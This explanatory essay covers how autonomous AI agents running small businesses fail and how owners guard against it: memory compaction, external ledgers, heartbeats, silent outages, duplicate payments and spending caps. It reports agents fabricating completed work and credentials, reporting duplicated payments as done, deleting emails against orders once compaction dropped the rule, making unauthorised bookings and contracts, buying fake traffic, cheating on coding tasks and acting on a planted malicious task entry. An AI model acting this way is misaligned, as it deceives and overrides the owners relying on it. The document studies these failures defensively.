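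A year earlier, Andon Labs' founders had examined whether full context windows explain why agents fail. In *Vending-Bench*, the first version of the vending machine simulation, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus tools for taking notes. For nine models, the day this memory filled up correlated weakly (0.167) with the day sales stopped, and they concluded that growing input could not by itself explain the failures. When they varied the memory of one model, GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse.

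The correlation is weaker evidence against Hanna Petersson's explanation than it looks. With only nine data points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.75, so the true correlation could still be strong. An agent also can't lose an old order until its memory is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their memory had filled, as expected if forgetting was the cause.

The transcripts are more informative. The agents that misread delivery dates remembered the right day but tried to stock the machine hours before the goods came. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, wrote itself a long summary every day and never looked one up, so an agent that keeps notes may not use them. Andon Labs could settle the question for Mona by checking, for each repeat order, whether the earlier order was still in the context window.

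Changing the model helped only partly. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, when Mona ran on GPT-5.5 and was checking supplies down to the box but had still forgotten to order cinnamon buns. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver could not get into the building.

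### Notes that are wrong

An agent that forgets an order can look it up if somebody recorded it. An invented fact is harder to deal with once it is in the records, because checking them only seems to confirm it.

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that the agents regularly made up work they had not done. Ash, the chief technology officer, reported in detail a 40% improvement in mobile performance when no development had taken place. Kyle, the co-chief executive, invented a Stanford degree and an investment of more than a million dollars. Once an agent had made something up, the claim entered its memory, and the agent later recalled it as true.

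The agents also forgot what they had done. They assigned tasks to the firm's one human intern and then forgot assigning them. The head of marketing dismissed her by voicemail and then messaged her on Slack as if she still worked there.

Ratliff estimated that "10% of the stuff they tell me is completely made up". This is an impression, not a count, but it shows how quickly bad notes can affect decisions. If one note in ten is false, a decision that draws on five notes has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of relying on at least one false note. Ratliff had to check everything himself, which was more work than he had expected. The agents did produce a working app prototype within three months, in a highly structured set-up.

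The AI Village offers a longer record. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and all share a group chat. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, counts 19 models and 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a newsletter, between April and December 2025. According to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it.

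Kozobarich observes that agents often catch a mistake within a session because they can compare what they believe with the log of what they did. After the log has been summarized several times, only the conclusion is left. A note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" may have started as a record of a quick look at the first page, and an agent reading it in the next session has no way to tell.

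Other agents then act on the false record. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place, recorded the results as software faults, and came to expect more of them. Tekofsky reports that its claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents agreed that it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. A false note can also survive correction. After a Village administrator explained that a real technical fault had caused one agent's breakdown, another agent still wrote in its memory that the first was "falsely claiming platform issues".

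Some errors grew as they passed from note to note. The agents had built a tool that checks who qualifies for state benefits, and the charity Heifer International politely turned it down. The agents recorded the reply as evidence of interest. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people. A shop agent could similarly turn a supplier's "we'll see what we can do about the price" into an agreed discount.

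These are individual incidents, and the Village has only one copy of each model with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a second Gemini would have formed the same belief about broken software. The models have also improved. Tekofsky found that o3 regularly invented resources such as a phone or a budget, and that GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025. But agents still left notes unread. Kozobarich describes agents that wrote handover guides and lists of lessons, never reread them, and then learned the same lessons again.

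Text that an outsider plants in an agent's memory can influence the agent's actions long after the session in which it arrived.

### How many rules survive a summary

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Willison quotes her as saying that this approach had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent then tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop.

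In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the case in 100 simulated sessions with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the rule. In broader tests, they placed one instruction at the start of each history of about 100,000 tokens, and the summary kept it only 17% of the time on average. When they shortened one kind of history to 10,000 tokens, the instruction survived about 90% of the time.

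Business agents usually read their rules from a configuration file. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact 20 such files from real agents, using the prompt that Anthropic's coding agent uses. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% did.

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules and the tenth was missing about two, because each summary started from one that had already lost some. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. In 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent, which the researchers also examined, 81% of the users' instructions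 survived.

| Experiment | What had to survive | After the first summary | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One instruction in a long history | 17% | Not measured |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in 20 configuration files | 53% | 10% after five |
| Salle and colleagues, benchmark | Three rules against cheating | 69% | 36% after ten |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Instructions from users | 81% | Not measured |

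The rates vary so much because the models, prompts and history lengths differ, and none of the rates comes from a shop. The real sessions are closest to what an owner would see, but their 81% combines kinds of instruction that the summaries lost at very different rates. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the work, and that it can continue without the rules, even though it needs them to do the work correctly. In a shop, a summary would probably keep "restock the candles" but might drop "don't order from Northlight".

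A lost rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, compacted the history and then made a request that the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time. All of these violations came when the summary had dropped the rule, and in those cases the violation rate was 38%. Combining this with the figures from Zerhoudi and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the risk. If 47% of rules are lost after one round of compaction, a request that a rule forbids leads to a violation about 18% of the time (0.47 × 0.38). After five rounds, the rate is about 34%.

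The owner's rules are the most vulnerable to compaction. Violations of a ban on purchases above $100 rose by 43 percentage points after compaction, while a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number had none. Training already makes a model refuse to disclose the number, but it doesn't cover this particular shop's $100 limit.

Chen also found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summary and in 53% when working from one by DeepSeek. Using a cheaper model to write the summaries may therefore save an owner money but lead the agent to break more rules.

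In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared summaries that kept the limits on what an agent might do with summaries that deliberately left them out. Agents took unauthorised actions in none of the cases where the summary kept the limits and in 87% of the cases where it did not. Because the researchers removed the limits on purpose, the 87% doesn't measure how often summaries lose them. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the tool needed for the forbidden action, and no violations occurred even when the agent had lost its limits.

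Agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, the agents that cheated started before the first summary, when they still had all three rules.

### Records outside the model

Ordinary software should keep the records of money, stock and commitments, and the agent should consult them rather than rely on its memory. Suppose a café uses 60 napkins a day and wants two weeks' supply, or 840. It has 500 on the shelf and 1,000 on order. When the agent tries to buy more, the software adds the two figures to get 1,500 and reports that the café needs none. This works whether or not the agent remembers the earlier order.

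The entries should come from the till, the bank, the suppliers' confirmations and the staff who unpack deliveries. The records should also list each promise with its due date, and the promise should stay open until somebody closes it. If the staff can read this list too, they will know in advance about commitments such as an event for 150 people.

Brady's system, which kept one agent going for 23 days, shows how such a ledger can work. In normal operation, its software adds records but never changes or deletes them. A correction is a new entry, and the software calculates the present state by replaying the entries in order. Brady can therefore trace any fact to the step that created it. This is most useful when a fact turns out to be false, because the owner can also find which later decisions relied on it. Ding and colleagues conclude that most work on agents' memory concentrates on storing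 and finding records, and that much less deals with repairing them.

Notes are still useful for information that doesn't fit in a ledger, such as which supplier is willing to haggle. Each note needs a source and a date. "40 candles arriving Thursday" would become "Order 1187, 40 candles, expected and not received. Supplier's email of 2 March: ships 5 March." The second version distinguishes shipping from arriving and shows a later session where to check. The agent should check a note with no source, such as Ash's 40% improvement, before acting on it.

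An agent should rely less on its notes as they age. In Brady's system, the confidence attached to a fact halves every 30 days, so a fact recorded at 0.9 drops to 0.45 after a month and to about 0.11 after three. This suits a supplier's price but would be wrong for a promise, which matters more as its date approaches. That is another reason to keep promises in the ledger.

Permanent rules belong in the same protected file as the owner's goal, and the harness should put them into the system message, the standing instructions at the top of every session. When Chen delivered a rule this way, compaction caused no extra violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in memory. Restoring the rule after every compaction also brought violations down to zero, and took about 47 tokens.

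An owner can undo this protection by sending a rule over Slack in the middle of a session, because that rule exists only in the history. The owner can add each new rule to the file instead, or software can do it. Wang and colleagues built a program that picks out such instructions and stores them separately from the summary, and more than 90% survived. Zerhoudi and colleagues had software sort each line by type and keep safety rules intact, and 96% of those rules remained after five rounds. The file's location also matters. According to *Keeping Claude Code Refactors Consistent Across Long Sessions* (2025), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, re-reads the main instruction file after compaction but reloads files in subfolders only when it next opens something there.

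The ledger will sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to check it against outside evidence at regular intervals. If the shop began the week with 40 candles, received 40 and sold 35, the ledger should show 45. If an employee counts 85, a delivery of 40 is missing from the records, most likely from a second order. The ledger should also be compared with the bank statement, and the week's outgoing emails checked for any promises that never reached the list. Whoever corrects a figure in the ledger also needs to check the agent's notes, because the agent may have copied the wrong figure there, and it will turn up again unless somebody removes it.

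### What good records cannot repair

A perfect ledger would not have stopped Mona from buying 120 eggs, although it would have stopped the second order. Records help only if someone has written down the relevant fact, and people rarely write down that a café has no stove. The people who set up the business know hundreds of such facts, and the agent learns which ones are missing from its records by making mistakes.

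An agent can also have the right record and ignore it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that over a long conversation, agents follow prohibitions less reliably but keep following instructions to do something. Re-reading the rules at the start of the day is therefore less effective by the end of it, and shorter sessions may help. Where breaking a rule would do serious damage, removing the tool that makes it possible is safer.

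Records also lose the context of a decision. The note "Stopped ordering pastries in August because of waste" can be true, dated and correctly sourced, and still mislead an agent in November, when nobody remembers that August was quiet. An owner can ask the agent to record its reason and a date for reviewing the decision, but when the agent writes the note, it still has to guess which circumstances will matter later.

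## Waking the agent and noticing when it stops

Good records help only if something makes the agent read them. A language model runs only when software calls it, so an agent that seems to manage a shop around the clock is a long series of short runs. Something outside the model has to start each one, usually a timer or an incoming event such as a customer's email. After a crash, software on the server has to restart the agent.

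Cloudflare's documentation on long-running agents describes an agent as a durable identity rather than an always-on process, because it spends most of its time waiting. On Cloudflare's platform, saved schedules survive a restart, but timers held only in a program's memory do not. If an agent uses an in-memory timer for its 9 a.m. stock check and the server restarts at 8, the check never runs and no error appears.

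### A heartbeat, step by step

A heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals to check whether anything needs doing. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the heartbeat in OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. Every 30 minutes by default, the harness sends the model a prompt to follow the checklist in a task file. The model does whatever is due, such as answering an email or messaging the owner. If nothing needs attention, it replies with a fixed phrase, which the harness discards. The agent then sits idle until the next wake-up.

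OpenClaw also runs cron jobs, which are tasks that start at a set time, such as a 7 a.m. briefing. In the two-week study, both mechanisms were buggy. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people had to restart jobs or tell an agent to check its email. A software update during the study fixed some of these problems. Even after that, the researchers did not see agents use the task file to plan their own work unless somebody told them to.

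The task file therefore needs to be written carefully and checked. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *After the Attacker Leaves* that once the file contained a malicious entry, most models acted on it again at nearly every wake-up.

### How often to wake it

A short heartbeat interval means more wake-ups to pay for, and a long one leaves customers waiting. Suppose a shop receives four emails a day, each hour of delay costs 30 cents per email in lost sales, and each wake-up costs 10 cents. With a heartbeat every h hours, an email waits h/2 hours on average. The delay costs 4 × 0.30 × h/2 = 0.6h dollars a day, and the wake-ups cost 0.10 × 24/h = 2.4/h dollars. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at h = 2, and comes to $2.40 a day. Waking the agent every 30 minutes or every eight hours would cost $5.10 a day.

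An owner can avoid much of this trade-off by having ordinary software check for changes and call the model only when it finds one. *GitHub Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a scheduled code-review agent that skips the analysis on quiet days. This could save hours of computing time over about 22 weekday runs a month. In the shop, a program could check for new email every minute and wake the model four times a day, for 40 cents.

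Such a program reacts only to events its author anticipated, so fully waking the agent each morning is still worthwhile. For example, a delivery that fails to arrive produces no email.

The interval can also vary. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) tests a schedule that waits longer after each check that finds nothing new and returns to the short interval once something changes. It also gives priority to checking the clock when a stored intention's time window is open. A shop's agent would then check a quiet supplier less and less often, but would still check on the day a payment is due.

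### Why the agent should not keep its own time

An agent told to "check back in an hour" cannot be relied on to time the hour itself. A model works from tokens and has no direct measure of elapsed time, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains. How long a reply takes depends on the hardware, the tools and the network, none of which appear in the text the model reads.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on 222 tasks for a full set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and timed them from outside. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39%, and Claude Fable 5.1 only 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long. On the longest requests, it usually stopped early, typically after about 30% of the requested time. Swapping the harnesses did not close the gap between Fable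 and Astra, so most of the gap comes from the model rather than the harness.

Removing the time cues from a finished run's history also made the agents worse at judging how long the run had taken. The typical error grew 2.5-fold for Astra and fivefold for Sol. Each wake-up message should therefore include the date and time.

A timestamp is only a partial fix. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on whether to look something up again after time had passed, and they often relied too much or too little on the old answer. A shop agent might, for example, use Friday's stock count on Monday. It is safer for software to calculate the delay and put "order 1187 is three days late" in the wake-up message.

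Agents can also forget to act. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents became much worse at acting unprompted on a stored condition as the context grew. When an agent's promise to answer a customer by Wednesday goes into the ledger, software should set a timer for Wednesday morning.

### Jobs that never start

Several developers have described agents that stopped without anyone noticing. These are small self-reports, and some of the writers sell guides or software on the subject. People also tend to write up their worst cases, so the reports are not evidence of how common the problem is, but they are useful for understanding how it happens.

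The most detailed account comes from Imoto, in *I Cron-Scheduled 7 AI Agents. 2 Silently Failed for 18 Days*. Imoto ran seven agents on daily or weekly timers, with a dashboard and alerts sent to a chat app. He renamed a file that two of the agents' scripts needed, and both scripts then crashed in their first lines, before reaching the code that sent alerts. The timer was set to discard error messages. The dashboard could count only processes that had run, so for 18 days it showed a flat line of five runs a day instead of seven.

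An agent can also stop while the software around it appears to be working normally. One of six agents that jerednel (2026) ran in a permanent loop crashed after hitting a request limit, but the software meant to restart it checked only the parent process, which was still running. The data was stale for four days before someone asked why a dashboard looked wrong. Swarms, a framework for building agents, documents a similar fault in its earlier versions, in which a single error permanently shut down the scheduler but the program that had started it received a normal-looking result.

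In *Why AI Agent Cron Jobs Fail Silently (And How I Fixed Mine)*, Renze found a skipped job after 14 hours, when somebody asked why a blog had not changed. The timer system in Idapixl's *The Alarm Clock Was Broken* was down for six days. In *Zero to Scale*, Bartak (2026) reports that a weekly briefing was also down for six days at Orbyt Labs, a software company Bartak founded, which has no paying customers and uses AI agents to maintain its code. The median of the five cases is six days, which would cost $7,200 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier.

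Orbyt's next failure came on 31 August 2026, when the company used up its budget for GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs on a timer and bills for the minutes they use. Its scheduled jobs stopped, and so did the alarms that should have reported the failure, because they ran on the same budget. A check on an outside system caught the outage. In *The Agent Never Ran. Neither Did Its Alarm* (2026), Bartak proposes deadlines, retry limits and a fallback, but does not claim that the whole company can run unattended.

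Orbyt (2026) also lists 46 failures, 19 of which involve checks that could not fail or that measured the wrong thing. According to one entry, a job that runs out of time counts as "cancelled", so an alarm set for "failed" does not go off.

An expired login can also stop an agent's reports, even when the timer works and the agent starts. If the agent reports problems by email and the email provider rejects its password, the owner hears nothing.

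On its second day in business, an AI agent called Tally described this gap in its own set-up in Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*: "A dead session can't say it's dead". Tally worked in a few scheduled sessions a day and had $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. Its point is correct, though the site is hardly independent evidence, since Tally had no revenue yet and was selling a $39 guide to running an agent the same way.

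### Agents that choose to sleep

An agent can also run without faults and do nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, almost all of the seven agents chose to sleep most of the time, although they had been told to make as much money as possible. The agent running on Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that it was inactive for more than 50 hours, which may include shorter pauses.

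Before sleeping, Muse had set up a résumé service, run into spam filters, and ordered 6,000 fake page views from a free trial of a bot-traffic service. Sleeping was probably the least harmful thing it did. The Qwen agent, which kept working, was the one that invoiced strangers. In a shop with customers, though, 40 hours of sleep would leave email unanswered for nearly two days.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found milder cases among the runs that seemed to follow instructions best. Of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify, 14 had explicitly slept after appearing to finish the task, so some runs were punctual only because they waited.

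A sleeping agent is hard to distinguish from one with no work, because both are quiet and cost little to run. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' status messages, recommends sending the "still alive" message from the agent's main work loop, because a separate thread could keep sending it after the work has stopped. The message should also include a counter that goes up whenever the agent makes progress.

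For a shop, software can compare this counter with the ledger. If a customer's email has waited four hours and the counter has not moved, something is wrong. If nothing is outstanding, the agent may sleep. The harness can also cap each sleep at, say, two hours, so that an agent that decides to wait 40 hours still wakes within two.

Sending the agent a message is a weaker test. SAM, a system for managing agents, prompts an agent that has gone quiet and, if it doesn't reply by a deadline, marks the task as failed and shuts down the machine. This detects a dead agent, but a sleeping one could answer the prompt and go straight back to sleep.

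### Work that never ends

Shapira and colleagues tested the opposite failure by trying to draw agents into endless loops. In the first attempt, someone other than the owner asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, but Ash stopped after about three minutes.

They then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch that file for staleness. Ash started one background program to update the file and another to monitor it, and said the setup was complete. Neither program had a condition for stopping. When they asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later, but it left both running and offered to build a larger version.

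In another attempt, the researchers told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

The conversation itself used few tokens, under 7,000 a day. Faster loops do more damage. Rock-Torcivia reports that at HurumoAI, the start-up Evan Ratliff staffed with agents, a joke about a company offsite set off more than 150 messages in two hours and used $30 of credit before he shut the agents down. At that rate, a day would cost $360.

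I worry more about how long the background jobs last than about what they cost, because each began as a routine request and became a permanent part of the server.

The owner can require an expiry date on every job the agent creates and have the scheduler, not the agent, delete the job on that date. A monthly list of everything still running catches any jobs this misses. The list has to come from the server, because *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's tools can report a job as stopped while it is still running.

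### Running twice, paying twice

Suppose the heartbeat fires every 30 minutes and Monday's stock order takes 40. The second run starts while the first is still comparing suppliers, finds no order in the ledger, and places its own. The usual protection is a lock. The first run writes an entry with an expiry time, and any later run that finds an unexpired entry exits. Without the expiry time, a crash would leave the lock in place and block every later run. The lock has to last longer than the slowest normal run, or two runs could still overlap.

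A restart creates a harder problem, because the agent may not know whether its last action went through. Suppose the agent tells the bank to pay a supplier $300 and the connection drops. The request may have been lost, the bank may have paid but its confirmation been lost, or the request may still be on its way. A careful agent checks the account, sees no payment and pays again. If the first request was only delayed, the supplier gets $600.

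*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot stop a request from going through twice unless the agent knows how long a request can take. The agent must eventually resend the request in case the first one was lost, but if the first was only delayed and arrives after the resend, both will go through.

Li then ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated billing, email and other services. The leading models were told to act exactly once. They repeated an action in 0.5% of episodes when a check could show whether it had already gone through, and in 56% when the first request was still being processed. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its report would not have alerted an owner.

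The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once and answers any repeat with the original result. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second.

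Software can remove that last weakness by making the key from the ledger entry before sending the request, for example "payment-order-1187" or "rent-2026-12". A session that starts after a crash finds the entry still open and sends the same key again. A key based on the current time would not work, because every retry would get a new one. Automatic retries need keys too, because retrying without them cut the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

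A wholesaler who takes orders by email has no such system. The agent can put the order number in the subject line and ask the wholesaler to ignore repeats, but that depends on a person noticing the repeat. It is better for the shop's own software to refuse to send a second order for the same ledger entry.

Owners also need a rule for runs the agent missed. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat misses 18 wake-ups during a nine-hour outage and needs only one to catch up, but a missed payroll run still has to happen. Late jobs should check that they still have permission before running.

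### A worked outside alarm

Unlike most alarms, an outside alarm goes off when a message fails to arrive. In Imoto's repair, a small wrapper script starts each agent, waits for it to finish, and sends the result to an outside monitoring service, which alerts him after 24 hours without one. Within ten minutes of him turning it on, both dead agents showed up with a configuration error.

For the candle shop, the alarm could work as follows.

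- **Signal:** after each 30-minute heartbeat, the wrapper confirms that the model replied and the ledger opened, then contacts the monitoring service.
- **Deadline:** the service allows 30 minutes plus a tolerance of 15, counted from the last signal.
- **Who is told:** the service texts the owner, and texts a second person if the owner has not confirmed within 20 minutes.

Detection takes longest when an agent dies just after sending a signal, because the service then waits the full 45 minutes before sending a text. If the agent dies just before its next signal is due, detection takes 15 minutes, and the average is 30. In general, the longest delay is the interval between signals plus the tolerance, and the average is half the interval plus the tolerance.

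| Signal every | Tolerance | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 25 hours | 13 hours |
| 1 week | 1 day | 8 days | 4.5 days |

A weekly job should therefore be paired with a trivial hourly one on the same server, with the same logins, which would reveal most faults before the weekly job is due.

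Too little tolerance for lateness causes false alarms. If an agent sends 48 heartbeats a day and 2% finish more than 15 minutes late, the owner gets about one false alarm a day and will soon ignore them. Waiting for two late heartbeats in a row raises the worst-case detection time to 75 minutes but, if delays are independent, cuts false alarms to about one every seven weeks. Imoto also gave "nothing to publish today" its own code so that a deliberate skip would not set off an alert.

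That distinction matters because many agents send no message when a run has nothing to report. Nous Research's troubleshooting guide for its Hermes agent notes that a job that runs but delivers nothing may have a delivery fault or may have deliberately marked its answer as silent. The monitoring service needs to receive all 48 daily messages saying that all is well, even though the owner doesn't need to read them.

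### Keeping the alarm separate

Orbyt's alarms failed because they shared a budget with the jobs. An alarm can also fail because it shares a scheduler with the jobs it watches. The newsletter Bashmatica describes an alarm that ran on GitHub's scheduler, as did the work it watched. On 9 July 2026, scheduled and other jobs on that service started late or not at all for more than nine hours, according to GitHub's availability report for that month. The August report lists another outage, which lasted 7 hours and 35 minutes.

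Suppose an agent runs on a platform that is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. An alarm on the same platform would be down for the same 44 hours. An alarm on a different, equally reliable platform would be down at the same time as the agent for about 13 minutes a year, if the two platforms fail independently.

The alarm needs its own server, login and payment method to be independent of the agent. If they share a card and the agent spends all the money on it, the monitoring subscription can't renew. The alarm's messages should go to the owner's phone, not to an inbox that the agent sorts. The agent should not have a password that lets it change the deadline or switch off the alarm.

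Some failures can be predicted. The UK Ministry of Justice has an alarm that warns staff when their allowance for automated jobs is running low, and its *Low GitHub Actions Minutes Procedure* lists whom to inform. The agent's owner can set similar warnings for logins and payment cards that are about to expire.

The alarm needs testing, because one that has never gone off may not work. Once a month, the owner can switch off the heartbeat without warning anyone and time how long the text message takes to arrive. When a real alarm arrives, someone still has to fix the fault. Two days after the outage that the outside check caught, Bartak decided to live with the month-end blackout for the time being. That is reasonable for a company with no paying customers, but it would be a poor choice for a shop that has to pay its staff.

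## Capping what the agent can spend

An alarm that texts the owner within 30 minutes is fast enough when an agent has stopped, but it can be far too slow when the agent is spending money. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) relays a case from Mandiant, Google's security firm, in which an accounting agent got caught in a loop and made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. The loop ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) traces it to one corrupted ledger entry that a formatting tool could not handle and the agent kept trying to correct.

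Half an hour at that speed costs $25,000. With a hard cap, software outside the agent stops the work when spending reaches a set limit. At about $3.33 a call, a $500 cap would have stopped this loop after 150 calls, in well under a minute.

### Three kinds of spending

Inference cost, the bill for running the model, grows with every token, even on days without customers. Purchases, such as stock and advertising, are paid for once. Commitments, such as leases, wages, subscriptions and promised refunds, keep costing money after the agent makes them.

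A cap has to work at the point of payment. The harness can refuse to call the model, and a bank can decline a card, but neither can cancel a debt. If a card limit blocks the rent payment, the shop still owes the rent. When Mona signed a three-year electricity contract for the Stockholm café, almost all of the cost was in later bills, so a daily limit on payments would not have stopped the agent from signing.

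### How small sums use up the runway

Runway is how long the money lasts at the present rate of loss. A shop with $24,000 that loses $2,000 a month has a runway of 12 months. But the owner should first subtract the cost of closing. If notice pay and the remaining rent come to $9,000, only $15,000 is left to lose, which lasts seven and a half months.

Suppose instead that the shop breaks even, so its $24,000 would last indefinitely. Each month the agent signs up for one more service at $100 a month, such as a design tool or a delivery tracker, and cancels none of them. The shop pays $100 in the first month, $200 in the second and so on, for a total of 50n(n + 1) dollars after n months. The total passes $24,000 in the 22nd month.

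An agent that did this for one month and then finished its task would have left the owner with one $100 subscription to cancel. If it kept doing this with no end date, it would put a healthy shop out of business in under two years, and a rule that flags payments above $100 would never catch it because no single payment exceeds that amount.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Nobody has measured how often agents overspend. The best collection of cases is in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026). Khan searched the public bug reports of 21 open-source projects for building agents, each with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. He searched for words such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget", and kept 110 reports from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns. In another 28, maintainers admitted that a spending control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such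 a control and five borderline cases.

A second person sorted the reports independently and largely agreed with Khan about each one's type. The two agreed much less about causes, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts below cover all 110 reports and are rough.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Endless retries and loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
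| Text sent to the model growing out of control | 13 |
| Stored data multiplying the cost | 13 |
| No spending limit in the software | 12 |
| Sub-agents multiplying the spending | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media inflating the text | 6 |

The losses are smaller than the headline cases suggest. The largest, about $2,150 by a single user, accounts for much of the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault in Claude Code that made it repeatedly compact its history. These cases mostly involve individuals and small teams, and the catalogue may miss larger losses because a financial company that loses $50,000 in an hour is unlikely to post about it on GitHub.

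Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how often. He also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without regard to cost and found similar reports in 12 of them. He found no case in which a limit had prevented the overrun before a user paid, but this is to be expected from a search of complaints, since people rarely file a bug report when they haven't lost money.

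### What Khan's remedy prevents

Khan built a budget that sets aside the worst-case cost of each model call before the call, and refuses any call that would go over the cap. He compared it with five common set-ups on a task that retries in a loop, with a cap of two cents. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs, and his never did.

Three of the five set-ups limited the number of steps, which does little to control cost because one step can be a hundred times as expensive as another. The other two tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. That extra call is a large overshoot on a two-cent cap, but an owner with a $20 daily cap can mostly ignore the overshoot unless calls cost $3 each, as the accounting agent's did.

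The remedy limits what a looping agent costs but does not stop the loop. For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same cost estimates did just as well. Khan's addition is to write the budget in the programming language Rust so that a program will not compile if it lets two sub-agents spend the same money. That removes a common programming error, but none of the 21 projects is written in Rust.

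For models that reason before they answer, the provider can bill for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit, so the worst-case estimate may be too low. Khan recommends relying first on the provider's controls for these models, which include many of the leading ones. The budget also covers only inference costs, so it would not have stopped Mona from ordering 6,000 napkins.

### A history that costs more every day

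Some runaway bills involve no loop. Suppose a heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, and each time the harness gives the model its whole history of 800,000 tokens. The model then reads 48 × 800,000 = 38.4 million tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the owner pays $38.40 a day, or about $14,000 a year, even if the agent has nothing to do.

This assumes one call to the model per wake-up. If answering an email takes five calls, the model reads the history five times, and that wake-up costs $4 instead of 80 cents. Providers usually charge less for text they have processed recently, but the discount may expire before the next wake-up.

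The bill also rises while the work stays the same. If each wake-up adds 5,000 tokens to the history, the first one costs half a cent, and the history reaches 800,000 tokens after 160 wake-ups, a little over three days. The first day costs $5.88. An owner who set the budget from that day's bill would be paying more than six times as much a day by the end of the week.

A daily cap of $10 would expose this problem but not solve it, because the agent would stop after 12 wake-ups, at six every morning. The solution is to start each wake-up as a new session that reads only the goal, the open entries in the ledger and the recent notes. If those come to 20,000 tokens, the model reads 960,000 tokens a day, and the daily bill falls from $38.40 to 96 cents.

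### When every check passes and the cap still breaks

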